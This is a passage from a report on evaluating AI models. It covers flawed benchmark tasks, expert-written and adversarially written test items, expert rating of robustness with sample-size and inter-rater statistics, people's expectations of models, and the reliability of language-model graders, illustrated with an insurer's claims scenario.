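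Auditing only the problems that a model fails also misses the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept an incomplete solution. This fault appeared in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 of these to be broken. A parallel review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, because the engineers did not examine the 445 tasks that the software had passed.

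A random sample gives a fairer estimate of the error rate across a whole benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. It found errors in 68, or 34%, which puts the rate for all 1,534 tasks between about 27% and 41%. BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile done their own manual review, changing 21 of the 68 tasks and leaving the other 47 as they were.

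These reviewers were probably not careless, since an over-strict test is hard to notice until a correct solution fails it. It therefore makes sense to check the items before the test and again after a few models have run it, when the second check can start with the items that every model failed. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents with emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 tasks and corrected 101. A person then carried out selected tasks that every model had failed on every attempt. This is an easy way to show that a task is possible, although it doesn't show that the scoring would accept every good solution.

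### What faulty tasks did to the results for agents

Earlier work had found such faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues scored their agents on both the full set and the 26 error-free tasks. On the error-free tasks, accuracy was generally higher, and predictability and safety were better for almost all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

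Removing faulty tasks improves predictability because a wrong answer key can make an agent appear overconfident when it isn't. For example, the agent may be 95% sure of a correct solution that the key marks wrong.

The other two measures, outcome consistency and robustness, probably changed little because of how they are calculated. An agent that is marked wrong on all five attempts at a task with a wrong answer key gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Robustness is the agent's score after rewording divided by its normal score. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the sound tasks normally and 72% after rewording. If half of the tasks in the full set are impossible to pass, its scores there are 40% and 36%, so the ratio is 0.9 in both sets. The drop is 8 percentage points on the sound tasks but 4 on the full set, so a tester who used the drop on the full set would underestimate the damage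 from rewording by half. With so few tasks, chance could also hide a small improvement.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) audited the same 50 tasks and found 25 of them faulty. In nine, the expected solution contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the full record of each attempt, without being told the score, and judged whether it deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

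Removing the faulty tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeded in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. These averages imply a success rate of under 2% on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test understated the agents' ability by about half. This conclusion needs some caution, because removing tasks that agents almost never solve always raises the average, even if the tasks are merely hard. But the manual check makes it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the gain, and the earlier audit had found many of the same faults.

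### Tests that experts write

The coding benchmarks were flawed partly because their descriptions and tests came from real software projects, whose developers had not written them to evaluate models. OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write for that purpose.

| Method | What the expert writes | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | A small edit that changes the right answer | "Water is dripping into the bath" becomes "Water is dripping into the fuse box" |
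| CheckList | A list of required abilities, with templates to test each one | "The [boiler, tap, pipe] was leaking but is now repaired" should be routine |
| AdvScore | Questions that people answer better than models | A customer jokes that the cellar is now a swimming pool |
| HealthBench | Criteria that earn or lose points | Points for telling the customer to switch off the electricity |

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020 to test whether a model's answer changes when it should. A model that labels every message "urgent" would lose no points when typing errors are added. Given the messages about the bath and the fuse box, it gets one right and one wrong, so it fails the pair. The expert's job is to know which detail decides the case. This work is slow. If writing an edit takes five minutes and having a second expert confirm the new answer takes another five, 500 edits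 need about 83 hours. Experts also edit the details they consider decisive, so they may never think to test another cue the model relies on, such as the length of the message.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in the same year, lets an expert produce more items in the same time. The expert lists what the model must be able to do and writes templates, which software fills in with different words. Wang and colleagues used the method to test negation and the order of events. In one of their items, Tony and Marilyn were both executives, Marilyn is now an assistant, and the model must give Tony's profession. If the template or the original answer key is wrong, the software will copy the mistake into hundreds of items. Even if both are right, a thousand items from ten templates test only ten ideas, so the tester should not calculate the margin of error as if they were a thousand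 independent questions. Wang and colleagues also point out that templates hardly transfer from one task to another, so the insurer would have to write its own.

Models may fail a question because it is unclear, so their failure alone does not make it a good test. *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025) describes AdvScore, a measure that therefore compares models with skilled people. A set of questions scores well if people do better on it than models and if it separates strong from weak respondents. Ambiguous questions lower the score. One question asked for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People were right 67% of the time and models only 8%, but the question scored just 0.19 because the sky has several colours and the question does not specify which part.

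In Sung's comparison of four question sets, the one that skilled writers produced in competitions scored highest. Another set, Bamboogle, was easier for models than for people. The method is expensive because it needs capable people to write and answer the questions, and testers must repeat the comparison as models improve. The choice of people also affects the result. For example, a question about a maritime painter may be easy for quiz champions but impossible for most customers.

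Requests for open-ended advice often have no single right answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, therefore grades replies using criteria from physicians. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped to build it. Each conversation has its own list of criteria worth positive or negative points, and a language model checks which of them a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

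Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. A reply earns 10 points for sending the parent to a doctor urgently and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that does all three scores 7 out of 15, or 47%, while a reply that only asks about symptoms scores 33%. The reply that recommends aspirin ranks higher, even though the physicians who wrote the criteria correctly identified the danger. A tester should therefore also report how often replies meet the most serious negative criteria. The criteria can also be biased, because they reflect the physicians' training and local guidelines. Longer replies may also collect more points by mentioning more things.

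HealthBench can also report the lowest score among several answers to the same question. If four answers score 90%, 85%, 80% and 20%, the average is 69% but the lowest is 20%. A patient who asks once may get any of the four, so the lowest score matters in medicine. As with the range over several wordings, two models' lowest scores are comparable only if both models gave the same number of answers.

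### Writing against one model

Writers of difficult questions often test them on a model as they work. For the ANLI dataset, Meta AI (2020) paid writers more if their statement fooled the current model. The writers also had to explain why they thought the model had failed, and a second person verified the explanation.

Having writers work against a particular model produces hard questions quickly but, like replaying saved attacks, it is unfair to that model. An equally good model with different weaknesses might answer half of the questions correctly and look far more robust. Meta AI reduced the problem by collecting questions in three rounds against different models. Wang and colleagues kept only attacks that fooled three models, to find weaknesses that many models share. This seems to have worked to some extent, because ELECTRA, which they had not attacked, scored lower on the finished test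 than a newly trained version of RoBERTa, which they had attacked. However, this one comparison cannot prove that the bias is gone.

Rewards also encourage repetition, since a writer who finds a tactic that works has little reason to look for another. Annotators labelled each of Sung's questions with the tactic used to defeat the models. With such labels, a tester can check whether one tactic dominates a test and limit the number of questions that use each.

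The insurer could ask its claims handlers to write 200 difficult messages without access to any model and another 200 while testing them on its current model. It should keep every valid message, including those the model handled correctly. If a competitor's model does better than the current one only on the second set, this is probably because the handlers wrote those messages against the current model.

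## Asking experts to rate robustness

Suppose the insurer's model writes replies to customers as well as sorting their messages. A customer writes, "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling around the light. What should I do?" A script can check the label "urgent" against an answer key, but it can't check whether advice about water and electricity is safe, so the insurer needs claims handlers to read and score the replies.

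A handler who reads one good reply learns that the model can answer that question in that wording, but not what it would have written if the customer had typed "watr comming thru the celing". In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, clinicians rated 305 chatbot answers for qualities such as safety and accuracy, and agreed closely with one another. But the researchers sent each prompt only once, so the ratings don't show how the chatbots would respond another time.

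A model can perform very differently from one run to the next. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models for automating medical assessment and ran each three times. Several performed flawlessly on one run and failed completely on another. Someone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

To judge robustness, raters need several answers to the same question. They can then decide whether the differences matter, a judgement that software makes badly. Suppose a customer is advised to "turn off the electricity at the fuse box" in one reply and to "cut the power at the consumer unit" in another. The two replies share few words but mean the same thing. Advice to "turn off the electricity at the wall switch" shares most of its words with the fuse-box advice, but following it could give the customer an electric shock.

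### A rating procedure

*Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* (Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim, 2026) describes a method that testers can adapt. Two thoracic surgeons rated the answers that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 gave to 79 questions. They practised on pilot answers, then scored the real ones independently, in random order, with the model names hidden. To check consistency, the researchers asked every question five times in fresh browser sessions. A question passed only if all five answers would lead a patient to the same understanding.

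They repeated identical questions, so they measured consistency and not robustness. With reworded or mistyped questions in place of the repeats, the procedure becomes:

1. Define the scale and write an example for every score. Ask about correctness and severity separately.
2. Have the raters score some practice answers, discuss where they differ, and rewrite any definition that they read in different ways.
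3. Collect the model's answers to the original question and to each checked variant, several times each. Remove the model names and shuffle the answers.
4. Show the original question above every answer, whichever wording produced it. A rater who sees the typing errors knows which answers come from the disturbed condition and may judge them more harshly.
5. Have at least two raters score each answer independently. Only then show them all the answers to a question together and ask whether the differences matter.
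6. Save these scores before the raters discuss them.

For the leaking ceiling, the rating form could look like this.

| Question for the rater | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Is this advice correct? | 0 wrong, 1 partly correct, 2 correct |
| What could happen to a customer who follows it? | 0 no harm, 1 inconvenience, 2 avoidable damage to the house, 3 injury |
| Would the customer do the same thing after reading any of these replies? | Yes or no, once for the whole set |

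The form covers the same quantities as a formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey that adds up the model's error on the original inputs, its error on the changed inputs and the distance between the two outputs. Users of the formula choose how to weight these parts. An insurer would probably give most weight to errors on the changed inputs, since a harmless difference between two correct replies would not cost it money.

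Severity needs its own score because a correctness scale can rate minor and dangerous errors the same. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim give their lowest accuracy score to an answer that is "completely incorrect or potentially harmful", so a wrong date for a medical discovery and a lethal dose could both score 1. If typing errors in the prompts led one model to give ten more wrong dates and another to give ten more lethal doses, both models' scores would fall equally.

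The same rater should score all the answers to a question, because some raters are much harsher than others. If a harsh rater scores the answers to the mistyped questions and a lenient one scores the rest, the model will look fragile even if its answers are equally good. Harshness distorts the comparison much less when the same rater scores both sets. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business experts score the long answers that six models gave to management questions. The ten harshest experts ranked the models in almost the same order as the ten most lenient, although they could not separate the top two.

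Hiding the source of an answer never works perfectly. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim acknowledge that raters can recognise a chatbot by its formatting. In a robustness test, a reply that begins "I assume you mean the ceiling" shows that the customer mistyped something. The tester can't delete such a sentence without changing the answer, but can ask the raters afterwards to guess which answers came from disturbed questions. If they guess much better than chance, recognising those answers may have influenced their scores.

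The tester also has to decide how many raters must report a danger before it counts. Taşkırdı, Şenbaykal Yiğit and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Providing Information on Pediatric Inborn Errors of Immunity*, had three specialists read answers about rare immune disorders in children and counted a safety problem only if at least two reported it. Suppose each specialist notices a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless answers, independently of the others. Requiring two reports would catch 78% of the dangers and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless answers. Requiring only one report would catch 97% of the dangers but wrongly flag 14% of harmless answers. It is sensible to publish the rate under the stricter rule and have somebody re-examine every answer that even one rater considered dangerous.

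### How many answers are enough

Suppose handlers read 60 randomly chosen replies and find none dangerous. If the true share of dangerous replies is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

At 95% confidence, as many as one reply in twenty could still be dangerous. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of replies.

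A tester can also work out in advance how many replies the handlers must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Replies needed | One rater's time at five minutes per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

These numbers are enough to find a failure, but not to measure how often it happens. If handlers find exactly one dangerous reply among 299, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.9%. The numbers in the table also apply only if handlers recognise every failure they read. If they notice only 80% of failures, they need to read 373 replies instead of 299 at a failure rate of 1%.

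Reading several wordings of each question makes the sample less informative than it looks. The 60 replies might concern 60 questions in one wording each or six questions in ten wordings. If the model tends to fail a question in all its wordings or in none, the handlers have really checked only six cases, and the limit rises from 5% to 39%. In practice the truth lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

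n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of replies, *m* the number of wordings per question and ρ (rho) the correlation between failures on the same question. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.3, 60 replies are worth about 16 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 17%. Many questions in two or three wordings are therefore better for estimating how often the model fails, while fewer questions in many wordings show more about why.

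Longer answers take experts more time to read. In *EuroExec*, one expert needed about five hours to evaluate the six models' answers to a single question. With 413 questions and two experts per answer, the evaluation took more than 4,000 hours. If Arnal and colleagues had asked each question in ten wordings, the evaluation would have taken over 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of work for one person.

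### When raters disagree

Two raters who score the same answers will not always agree, and the usual measure of how well they do is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two handlers each pass 90 of 100 replies.

| | Handler B passes | Handler B fails |
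|---|---|---|
| Handler A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Handler A fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90% of the replies. But if each passed 90% without reading them, both would pass a reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each handler had passed only half the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. On the scale that Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim use, 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial", although the handlers agree on 90% of replies in both cases. A test of a good model will produce few failures, so its kappa will tend to be low.

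This is a common complaint about kappa, but the low value is also useful. At least one handler failed 15 of the 100 replies, and both failed only five of these. Such raters are not very dependable for finding dangerous replies. If each had passed 95 replies and they had again agreed on 90%, they would not have agreed on a single failure. Kappa would then be slightly below zero, while 90% agreement would still look respectable.

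Other coefficients calculate chance agreement differently. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, experts scored how consistently five chatbots answered repeated questions about bone stress injuries, and their agreement was 0.95 on Gwet's AC2. AC1, the simpler version for pass-or-fail scores, puts chance agreement in the handlers' table at only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% and gives them 0.88 instead of 0.44. Both numbers are valid, but readers need to know which coefficient the researchers used to interpret them, and the full table of passes and failures is more informative than either.

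For scales with several grades, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the quadratic weights that Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim chose, a difference of three grades counts nine times as much as a difference of one. They could not calculate a kappa for consistency because the two surgeons judged it together. The published consistency rates therefore reflect one joint opinion, and nobody knows how often another pair of surgeons would agree with it.

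Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *EuroExec*, experts scored general qualities such as reasoning from 1 to 5 and also checked whether each answer met a list of specific requirements. The correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.29 for the general qualities but 0.52 for the checklist. If these experts are typical, the insurer would need ten raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 with the general scale but only four with the checklist, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average over several raters. "Does the reply tell the customer to keep away from the light?" is therefore a better item for a rating form than "Is the reply safe?", as long as the checklist covers the dangers that matter.

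Arnal and colleagues also found that 100 to 150 questions were enough to rank the six models reliably, although two experts' preferences for the same answers agreed only modestly (a Kendall's tau of 0.34, or about ten of the 15 pairs of models in the same order). Disagreements about single answers largely cancel out over a hundred questions, so the insurer can rely on average ratings to compare two models. But it needs a third handler or a discussion to decide whether one particular reply is dangerous.

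### Judging a model from a few examples

So far the raters have scored only answers they have read. Managers often also want a prediction, such as whether ten good replies mean the insurer can trust the model with the next thousand. Researchers have studied how people make such predictions, though mostly with members of the public and older models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples from an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it. In later rounds, the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to change participants' estimates.

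They then trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs and compared these beliefs with the performance of eight language models. Each prediction earns

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α (alpha) is the weight of wrong answers. With α = 1, the score suits somebody who uses a model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it. With α = 99, it suits somebody who insists on 99%. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1.

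GPT-4 had the best total of the eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569, but the worst at 99%, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people who see a correct answer expect too much of the model's other answers. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the evidence from the 99% threshold is weak. The much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392 there, only 0.013 more than GPT-4, in a test with 500 sampled pairs of questions, and people's beliefs about the models were themselves predictions.

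One of their examples is close to a robustness test. After seeing Llama 2 70B keep track of players who swapped positions in a football match, people became more confident that it would solve a second problem with nearly the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a better model can do worse in use if people misjudge where it works. Suppose one model handles only household claims. The staff notice this, give it 1,000 household messages and get 1,000 right answers. A second model handles those messages equally well and also half of the boat claims, so it is at least as good as the first on every message. But after seeing it succeed with a few boat claims, the staff give it 1,000 of those too, and its overall accuracy falls to 75%.

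People seem to misjudge models partly because they treat them like other people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, an experimental study from 2023, found that participants expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In the laboratory experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants read too much into failures on tasks that people find easy. A claims handler who sees the model fail on a misspelling that any colleague could read may therefore dismiss it too quickly. Another who sees it handle a difficult liability case in perfect English may wrongly assume that misspellings won't affect it.

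In a newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux, because it does not rule out a small effect on bids, and failures on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones.

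The number of failures did affect the bids, but not by much.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell by 6 cents, while the break-even bid fell by 20, so somebody who knew only the bids would have had trouble telling a tool that worked nine times out of ten from one that worked half the time. This does not prove that participants ignored most of what they saw. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration, and many people bid cautiously when they might lose money.

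Even when people have the answer in front of them, they often miss its errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models up to GPT-4 on additions, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting data, with 15 natural wordings of the instructions for each. The models did worse on questions that people considered hard, so human expectations were informative on average, but the models still made errors on very easy questions. Later models were less sensitive to wording than earlier ones, although some sensitivity remained at particular levels of difficulty. Later models also evaded fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible.

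The researchers then asked people to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams could be called safe, because errors were rare enough and people were good enough at spotting them. Both tasks are easy to check. Anyone can count the letters of an anagram, for example. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical.

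The study included no models that reason at length or use tools, so its results about language models are out of date. Its results about people may hold for longer, but most participants were not experts. A claims handler would surely spot bad advice about a leak more often than a random member of the public. There appears to be no direct replication with current models and specialist raters.

Experts' expectations do carry some information. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts and models predicted the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had judged easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. An experienced handler can therefore probably say which kinds of claim will give a model trouble. Predicting which individual answers will change with the wording is harder, because the affected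 questions mostly differed from model to model in the tests with irrelevant text.

### Do expert ratings match measured results?

No published study appears to have directly compared experts' ratings of several models' robustness with the same models' results on an automated stress test. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which experts judged repeated answers to unchanged questions, and from comparisons between quality ratings and automatic scores.

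Taşkırdı and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They put 20 questions about childhood immune disorders to ChatGPT-4o three times, on different days and devices. Software found the repeated answers 86–87% similar on average, which the researchers describe as high reproducibility, but three specialists found clinically meaningful differences between the answers to three of the questions. With so few questions, the true share of questions with such differences could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

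The average similarity was unlikely to reveal those three cases. Part of the reason may be that the software removed stop words, common words that contribute little to a text's topic, before comparing the answers. Standard lists of stop words often include "not". If the software removed "not", "this child should receive live vaccines" and "this child should not receive live vaccines" would become almost identical. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim decided against automated similarity because small differences in meaning can have large clinical consequences.

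Other studies had experts judge repeated answers but did not compare the ratings with an automatic measure. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim found all five answers equivalent for 88.6–96.2% of questions, depending on the chatbot. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, 14 of 16 answers received the same accuracy rating in two sessions four days apart. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reviews studies on cancer treatment decisions. In one of them, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses for 362 breast cancer patients were fully consistent, while in another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

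These percentages do not rank the models. Requiring five answers to match is stricter than requiring two. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of deviating from the usual advice, 94% of questions pass with two answers and 86% with five. Two answers can also receive the same accuracy rating while recommending different treatments. None of the figures measures how the models would have responded to a reworded question.

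Studies that compare human ratings with benchmark scores cover more answers but are less directly about robustness. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid 2,104 people to compare answers from four Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, in more than 13,000 exchanges. At least three people judged each pair. The researchers then correlated these preferences with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks. Most correlations were strongly positive, so they suggested that cheap benchmarks can predict what people prefer.

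The main exceptions were adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety, which are the categories closest to this report's subject of robustness to attack. In these categories, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

Four models are too few to settle either point. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant on its own. Two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order one time in 24, and the researchers compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human scores, which makes 8,800 pairs. The models came from one family and differed mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with everything else that does. The study is reasonable evidence that larger Llama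 2 models scored higher and pleased people more, but weak evidence that a benchmark could replace raters when a company compares models from different developers.

*EuroExec* compared newer models from five developers and used specialists as raters. The company Sovrano AI recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote questions from cases they had worked on. For 32 of the questions, the researchers also measured how much the wording of the models' answers overlapped with an expert's answer, using two scores, ROUGE and BLEU. The version of ROUGE they used is based on words that appear in the same order in both texts, and BLEU counts short sequences of words that both texts share.

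| Model | BLEU | ROUGE | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.7 | 0.43 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 0.36 | 3.10 |

Mistral Large ranks last on both scores, as it did with the experts, but the other five models score almost the same. Across individual answers, the correlation with the expert ratings was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, so the scores account for only about 7% and 14% of the variation in the ratings. This is good evidence against using word overlap to grade long professional advice. Using it to detect changed answers would mean comparing two answers from the same model. *EuroExec* did not examine this, but the wall switch and vaccine examples suggest that word overlap would fail there too.

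The study's main comparison with people needs more caution. On a subset of 33 questions, experts' answers met the standard for a solved task 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the full set. But the experts had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew exactly what a good answer had to contain. They had also rewritten their questions, about thirty times on average, until a smaller model could meet no more than 60% of the requirements. Both choices widen the gap between the experts and the models. In the blind rankings, which depend less on the checklist, raters still put the expert's answer first on 74% of the questions.

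The insurer could carry out the missing comparison on a small scale. It would take 100 customer questions and collect the model's replies to the original wordings. One group of handlers would read only these replies and name the 15 questions on which they expect a rewording to change the advice. The insurer would then run the reworded questions several times each, and a second group would judge the complete sets of replies without knowing the predictions. If the advice changes on 15 questions, guessing would identify about two of them. Six or more correct predictions would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so they would be good evidence that handlers can predict which questions are fragile. If the handlers find only two or three, the insurer should use them to judge complete sets of replies and leave the search for fragile questions to the automated test.

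## Grading with a language model and correcting it with expert labels

Suppose the insurer wants to know how often its model gives customers bad advice. Reading 10,000 replies at five minutes each would take one handler 833 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for the next model. Arnal and colleagues point out that an organisation may have lost access by then to the experts who rated the first model.

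*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language-model graders, explains that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program that assesses open-ended answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a trade-off between quality of judgement and scale, and language-model graders are an attempt to get enough of both.

The tester gives the grader the customer's question, the model's reply and a description of a good reply, sometimes with an expert's answer for comparison. The grader returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two replies. Scores are more likely than choices to shift when the tester changes graders, so a robustness test should use the same grader, version and instructions for the original and altered questions.

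### Three properties of a grader

Repeatability means that the grader gives the same reply the same grade each time. Agreement means that its grades match those of experts. Stability means that the grade stays the same when only the reply's style changes. A grader that passes every reply is perfectly repeatable and stable, but it can't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

The grader's stability matters most in a robustness test because disturbing the question can change how the model writes as well as what it advises. A model may begin its reply to a mistyped question by apologizing for not being sure what the customer meant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. With such a grader, the insurer could measure a change in quality even though the advice was the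 same. Experts who had checked the grader only on replies to clean questions would probably miss the problem.

Testers can check for some of these faults without expert labels. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a good answer and damages it, for example by removing sentences, changing numbers or padding it with repeated sentences. The grader then picks the better of the two answers, once in each order. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, picked the original 81.5% of the time in English but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. In Swahili the figures were 66% and 48%.

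The grader was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, but it preferred the padded answer in 10 of 40 comparisons in Hindi (25%) and 3 of 40 in English (7.5%). The comparisons came from only ten original answers per language, which is too few to establish a difference between the languages. The method is cheap enough to repeat on a larger scale.

The insurer could take 50 replies that its handlers have passed and put a dangerous error in each, such as changing "fuse box" to "wall switch". It could also make a second set by giving the originals a new greeting, an apology or bullet points. A good grader fails the replies with errors and passes the second set.

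### Repeatable grades that experts would not give

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares four graders with 15 counselling experts. In 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, one language model played the counsellor and another played the client. Eight to ten experts scored each session from 1 to 5 on overall quality, empathy and three other criteria. Each grader scored every session three times.

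Repeatability ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the grader and the quality being graded. The measure is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than between runs. When the sessions all deserve similar scores, it can be low even if a grader's scores hardly change from run to run. This probably explains some of the lowest values, which were for how well the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change. The simulated clients rarely resisted, and the experts hardly agreed with one another on this quality either.

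High repeatability did not ensure agreement with the experts. On empathy, every grader's repeatability was at least 0.84, but GPT-5.5 scored the sessions about 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the experts did. All four graders scored overall quality too high, by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Generosity alone would do little harm to a robustness test because, like a human rater's harshness, it largely cancels out when the same grader scores both conditions. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo played the counsellor in six sessions with a minimal instruction and six with a structured one, so the two conditions can be compared. The table shows the average scores for overall quality.

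| Scored by | Minimal instruction | Structured instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, while GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the other sessions higher. A developer who relied on either model would have chosen the worse instruction. Six sessions per instruction are too few to show that these graders generally get such comparisons wrong, but subtracting one condition's scores from the other's evidently does not remove every grading error.

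All four graders did agree with the experts that the structured sessions were better on empathy and partnership (how well the counsellor worked with the client as an equal). GPT-5.5 scored the structured sessions 4.00 on partnership and the other set 2.61. Graders therefore seem to do better with specific questions than when asked for an overall verdict. In their written reasons, the graders often praised a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning, whereas the experts complained of shallow reflection on the client's feelings.

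The expert panel is also an imperfect standard. Kiuchi and colleagues gave the experts no joint training, and the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on most qualities. Averages over eight to ten experts are much more reliable. The first author heads the association that funded the study, although the experts did not know which instruction had produced which session.

### Agreement depends on the task

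A grader that works for one task may fail at another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. The researchers gave these items to 11 models and measured how well the models agreed with the human judgements. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the best model on average, as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how well single human raters agreed with the combined verdict of all the raters, where the researchers could calculate it.

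| Task | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies follows the instruction | 0.84 | – |
| The same task with adversarial examples | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is true to its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
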